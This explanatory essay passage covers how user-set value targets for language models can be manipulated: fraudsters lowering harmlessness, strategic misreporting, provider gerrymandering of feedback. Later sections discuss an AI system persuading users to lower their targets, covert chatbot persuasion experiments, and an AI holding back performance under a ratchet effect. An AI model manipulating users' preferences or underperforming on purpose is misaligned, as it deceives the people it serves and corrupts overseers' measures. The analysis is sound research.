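Language models lack several things that make this work in radiotherapy, including a reliable way to predict outcomes. Planning software can use physics to calculate a radiation dose close to what the patient will receive. In Howard and colleagues' tests, converting a navigated plan into one the machine could deliver changed average doses by at most 0.7 gray. A harmlessness score is a much weaker guide to harm, and it may be least reliable when a user pushes its slider to the end.

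Blending is also far more predictable for radiation plans than for language models. Half of one plan plus half of another gives roughly the average of their doses, so 46 plans are enough for 15 sliders. Averaging the parameters of two language models is not guaranteed to average their behavior, so a developer may have to train and test many more combinations. Covering all weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 settings for two values, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten.

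Finally, a physician choosing a plan for one patient can see the whole plan on one screen, but a chatbot user can read only a sample of the replies a policy would produce, because the policy covers every prompt that anyone might send. Sliders are therefore most promising for two or three values that show up in almost every reply, such as length or formality, with the other values fixed at levels the user cannot change.

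## How targets set by users can be manipulated

Users who adjust a slider for harmlessness can affect people who never see it, whereas a slider for length mostly affects the person who moves it. Users can also misreport what they want when several of them share one model, and the company that runs the model can influence the levels they choose.

### Levels that put other people at risk

Suppose a developer lets users set a target level for each value, and someone planning a fraud sets helpfulness to 90 and harmlessness to 40. The program returns policy A, although the victims of the fraud would never have agreed to that level of harmlessness. An obvious defence is to prevent users from setting harmlessness below 55.

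The limit has to apply to policies as well as requests. If the fraudster asks for 100 for helpfulness and 55 for harmlessness, A misses the harmlessness target by 15 points and B misses the helpfulness target by 20. The achievement function selects the policy whose largest miss is smallest, which is A, even though A scores 15 points below the limit. The developer can prevent this by deleting every policy that scores below 55 for harmlessness before the program processes any requests, so that the fraudster gets B.

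Users also control the prompts, so someone could hide one dangerous question among many innocent ones and keep the average score above the minimum. A minimum that protects other people should therefore apply to each reply individually.

Letting users choose weights, with a cap on the helpfulness weight, would be less reliable. In the table, the weighted sum selects A once the helpfulness weight exceeds about 0.69, so a cap of 0.65 would prevent users from getting A. But if the next version of B scored 55 for harmlessness instead of 62, the weighted sum would select A at any helpfulness weight above 0.6, and users could get A without exceeding the cap.

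OpenAI sets limits of this kind in words instead of scores. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. In the October 2025 version, root-level rules come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them. Below them are system-level rules, which only OpenAI can change, then instructions from developers who build on the model, and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and users can override them without saying so. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to waive the guideline against swearing.

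The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found this ranking essentially unchanged. However, the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions moved from root level to user level. Users can now explicitly override this rule, even though side effects often fall on other people. The change may make little practical difference because the remaining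 root-level rules apply regardless.

A written limit may also not be enforced. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

Developers have reason to set few limits on the targets users can choose. OpenAI argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean settling moral questions on a very broad scale. Every limit settles such questions to some degree. A lower limit on harmlessness is easy to justify because it protects people who have no say in the target, but a limit on how blunt a reply may be is much harder to justify.

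### Users who share one model

Sometimes several people have to share one level. Suppose five users of the same model want harmlessness levels of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, and the developer sets the level at the average, 52. The user who wants 60 can get it by reporting 100, which raises the average to 60.

The median, which is the middle of the five reports in order, is 50 with or without this lie. The user who wants 60 could change it only by reporting a number below 50, which would lower it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to users who want less than 50, and the user who wants exactly 50 has no reason to lie.

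Both rules are forms of goal programming, with each user's preferred level $t_i$ as a target for the shared level $t$:

$$\min_t \sum_i |t - t_i| \;\text{ gives the median,}\qquad \min_t \sum_i (t - t_i)^2 \;\text{ gives the average}$$

In the example, the median gives the smaller sum of absolute deviations (90, compared with 92 at the average), while the average gives the smaller sum of squared deviations (2,680, compared with 2,700 at the median). Exaggerating works with squared deviations because a report has more influence on the shared level the farther it is from that level. With absolute deviations, every report above the level has the same influence, whether it is 60 or 100.

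The developer may think that a level below what a user wanted is worse than a level above it. If the developer counts those shortfalls double, the choice moves from 50 to 60, the fourth-lowest of the five reports, and users still gain nothing by exaggerating.

If everybody exaggerates, the average no longer reflects what people want. On a scale from 0 to 100, the five users would end up reporting 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100, and none of them could do better by changing their report. The average happens to be 50, the same as the median. But if the users wanted 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, the first would report 0 and the others 100. The average would then be 80, the lowest level that anyone wanted, while the median of the levels they wanted would be 90.

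A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules under which each person reports only their preferred level. Suppose such a rule is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and never picks a level when another would suit some people better and nobody worse. Moulin proved that the rule must then take the median of people's reports together with a smaller number of fixed ballots. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call these fixed ballots phantom voters.

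A developer can use fixed ballots to make a shared level harder to move. With five users and four fixed ballots at 60, the level stays at 60 unless all five users want it higher or all want it lower.

Moulin's theorem assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite level and likes other levels less the farther they are from it in either direction. This assumption can fail. Suppose the user who wants 90 is a company that would otherwise prefer a nearly unfiltered model, at 20, to which it could add its own filter. The company likes levels in the middle least. Honest reports give a median of 50, but if the company reports 0, the median falls to 40, which it prefers to 50.

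### Why several values are harder

With several values, the developer can take a separate median for each one. This is still strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked and separable, where separable means that the level someone wants for one value doesn't depend on the levels of the others. But people who care about trade-offs often have preferences that aren't separable. A hospital might want a very helpful model only if the model is also very harmless. If the hospital expects the harmlessness median to be low, it has a reason to report a helpfulness level below its ideal.

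Taking the median separately for each value can also produce a combination that nobody wants. Suppose three users share a model scored on helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, and each wants 90 for a different value and 40 for the other two. The median is 40 for every value, so each user gets 50 points less than they wanted on the value they care about. If each user instead wants 80 for two values and 20 for the third, with a different third value each time, the medians are 80, 80 and 80, which the model may be unable to reach. The developer then needs a compromise rule, under which the level reached on one value may depend on the targets users report for the others. This can make lying worthwhile again.

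Asking users for weights doesn't solve this problem. With two values, a single number describes the weights, and the developer can use the median of users' reports. With three, the medians may not add up to one. If three users each put 0.8 on a different value and 0.1 on each of the others, all three medians are 0.1. The developer can rescale them to one third each, but every weight then depends on the reports about all three values, so users can influence one weight by misreporting another.

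### Misreporting to a reward model

Developers collect comparisons between replies more often than weights or levels, but people can misreport comparisons too. According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), pooling comparisons from people with different preferences works like a Borda count, which can give raters a reason to lie. In a Borda count, an option gets a point for every option ranked below it, so voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

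Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a method maximizes the sum of two raters' rewards. One rater cares only about helpfulness and the other only about harmlessness. One reply scores 0.5 on both values, and another scores 0.75 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. If both raters are honest, the first reply wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. But the helpfulness rater can answer as though harmlessness were bad, with a weight of −1. This cancels the other rater's weight on harmlessness, and the second reply wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The dishonest rater's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the honest rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

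Preventing such lies can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, a strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. Single-peaked preferences allow the median to avoid this result.

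Their own method estimates each rater's weights on a set of features and takes the median weight for each feature, allowing for errors in the estimates. It is approximately strategyproof and gets closer to the best policy as the number of raters and comparisons grows. But the proof assumes that each feature's average can take any value within its range, whatever the other averages are. If the features were helpfulness and harmlessness, some policy would have to score 90 on the first and 92 on the second, and there would be no trade-off to settle. So the guarantee doesn't cover the conflicts where developers most need it.

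Another approach is to pay raters in a way that rewards honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) lists this among recent proposals, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Payments would be particularly awkward for ordinary users, who may care far more about the model's behaviour than about a small sum.

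### Providers that choose whom and what to ask

A provider can still manipulate the result of a strategyproof rule by choosing whose reports count. In the group of five, it could get a median of 60 by asking only the users who want 50, 60 and 90, or a median of 40 by asking only those who want 20, 40 and 50.

*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that a provider can steer a model even when everyone rates the same number of replies and answers honestly. The researchers took existing data in which 104 people had judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe. They used each person's past answers to help predict which replies that person would call unsafe, then chose who judged what to get as many "unsafe" verdicts as possible. Every person still judged three replies, every reply still had three judges, and the gender balance of each panel stayed the same. A model trained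 on these judgments flagged 72% of new replies as unsafe, compared with 16% under assignments that ignored past answers. On a different split of the data, the figures were 5% and 0%, so the size of the effect varies a lot.

As a defence, the provider can commit to a public rule that assigns some of the ratings without using anyone's past answers. In a second task, where people rated hazards in road videos, this narrowed the gap between models steered towards high ratings and models steered towards low ones. An auditor should therefore check which replies each person rated, as well as how many.

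A provider can also influence users through the choices it shows them. Suppose a user wants fairly high harmlessness and sets the slider 80% of the way up. If the program shows the full range in the table, from 40 to 92, the user has asked for about 82. If it leaves out D and E, the range ends at 70 and the same position means 64. The default setting can also influence the level people choose, even when nobody intends it to. Using weights instead doesn't avoid the problem, because their effect also depends on which policies are on the list. The provider can publish the full range and the reason for its default, and an auditor can check whether users given different defaults end up with different levels.

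### Systems that gain from a lower target

Suppose the developer rewards a system for keeping its shortfall from the user's targets small. The target for harmlessness is 68 and the system's policy scores 62. The system could remove the shortfall by improving the policy by six points or by convincing the user to lower the target to 62. If persuasion is easier, training will favour it, even if nobody intended this.

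*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this incentive in general. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them, so the first one earns a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns +100. The total after three steps is +100, so a system that maximizes total reward, with each step scored by Bob's preferences at the time, will convert him. The example illustrates what such an objective rewards and does not show that existing chatbots behave this way.

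One could judge the system by the preferences Bob had at the start. In the running example, this would mean always using the level the user first set, so the system would gain nothing by lowering it. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a client's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorsed them when the system learned his preferences. They compare eight objectives and find that each either tends to reward undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

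The developer can still reduce the system's incentive to persuade users to lower their targets. The developer could have users change their targets on a screen that the system doesn't control, and could give the system no credit for meeting a target that a user lowered on its advice.

Weights create a similar incentive. Under policy B with equal weights, the total is 71. If the system persuades the user to put a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the total rises to 78.2 without any change in policy. Targets are safer in this respect, because the incentive ends once the target level has fallen to 62, whereas with weights it continues until all the weight is on helpfulness.

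### How far a chatbot can move people

The danger depends on how easily a system can change what people want. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. All participants first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

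Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a monthly payment of \$1,500, and the smaller one was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so it may have faded later.

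Covert persuasion had few chances to work. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. But rarity isn't the only explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings to raise the subject heard more of the arguments and were no more persuaded. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

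Users come to a target-setting system to discuss the levels, so the system doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is therefore a closer comparison. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, but less than half that of the open conversation. People may also hold weaker views about a harmlessness level than about social media, which would make them easier to persuade.

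Users partly noticed the eight-week campaign. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it, by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. Such small differences would hardly alert an individual, but an auditor could find the bias by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions and looking for changes. The provider could also let some randomly chosen users set their levels without the system's help. If the other users chose lower levels on average, that would be evidence that the system was influencing them.

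### When people are judged by a target

Targets can also distort the behaviour of the people responsible for meeting them. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some services recorded far more response times just under eight minutes than just over, whereas real journey times would tail off more smoothly. An official review found evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" their times. Services could also influence their results by deciding which calls counted as life-threatening and when to start the clock.

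A developer who has to reach 68 for harmlessness can do much the same by choosing a lenient judge or leaving difficult prompts out of the test. Reply scores that cluster just above 68 are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove cheating, because a model trained to reach 68 may produce such scores without any manipulation. Scoring the same replies with a new judge would help tell the difference. If many of the narrow passes become clear failures, the original scores were misleading. Bevan and Hood suggest making assessment less predictable, which a developer could do by having outsiders choose the prompts and the judge after training.

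A weight on response time would have removed the sudden drop in reward at eight minutes. Changing a record from 8:01 to 7:59 would then have gained a service almost nothing. But every understated minute would have counted for something, and a service could have made up for a very late ambulance with slightly faster journeys elsewhere. (Adding up scores also invites the padding seen in the medical rubric experiments.)

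Bevan and Hood also discuss the ratchet effect, in which managers hold back because their superiors base next year's target on this year's results. Suppose a team could reach 75 for harmlessness when the target is 68. If its next target will be whatever it achieves now, it has a reason to stop at 68. An AI system that could predict how its scores affect later targets might have the same incentive. Fixed weights avoid this because an extra point now doesn't make later points harder to earn. With targets, the developer can set the levels for several releases in advance, or base them on which replies people find acceptable rather than on the last model's score.
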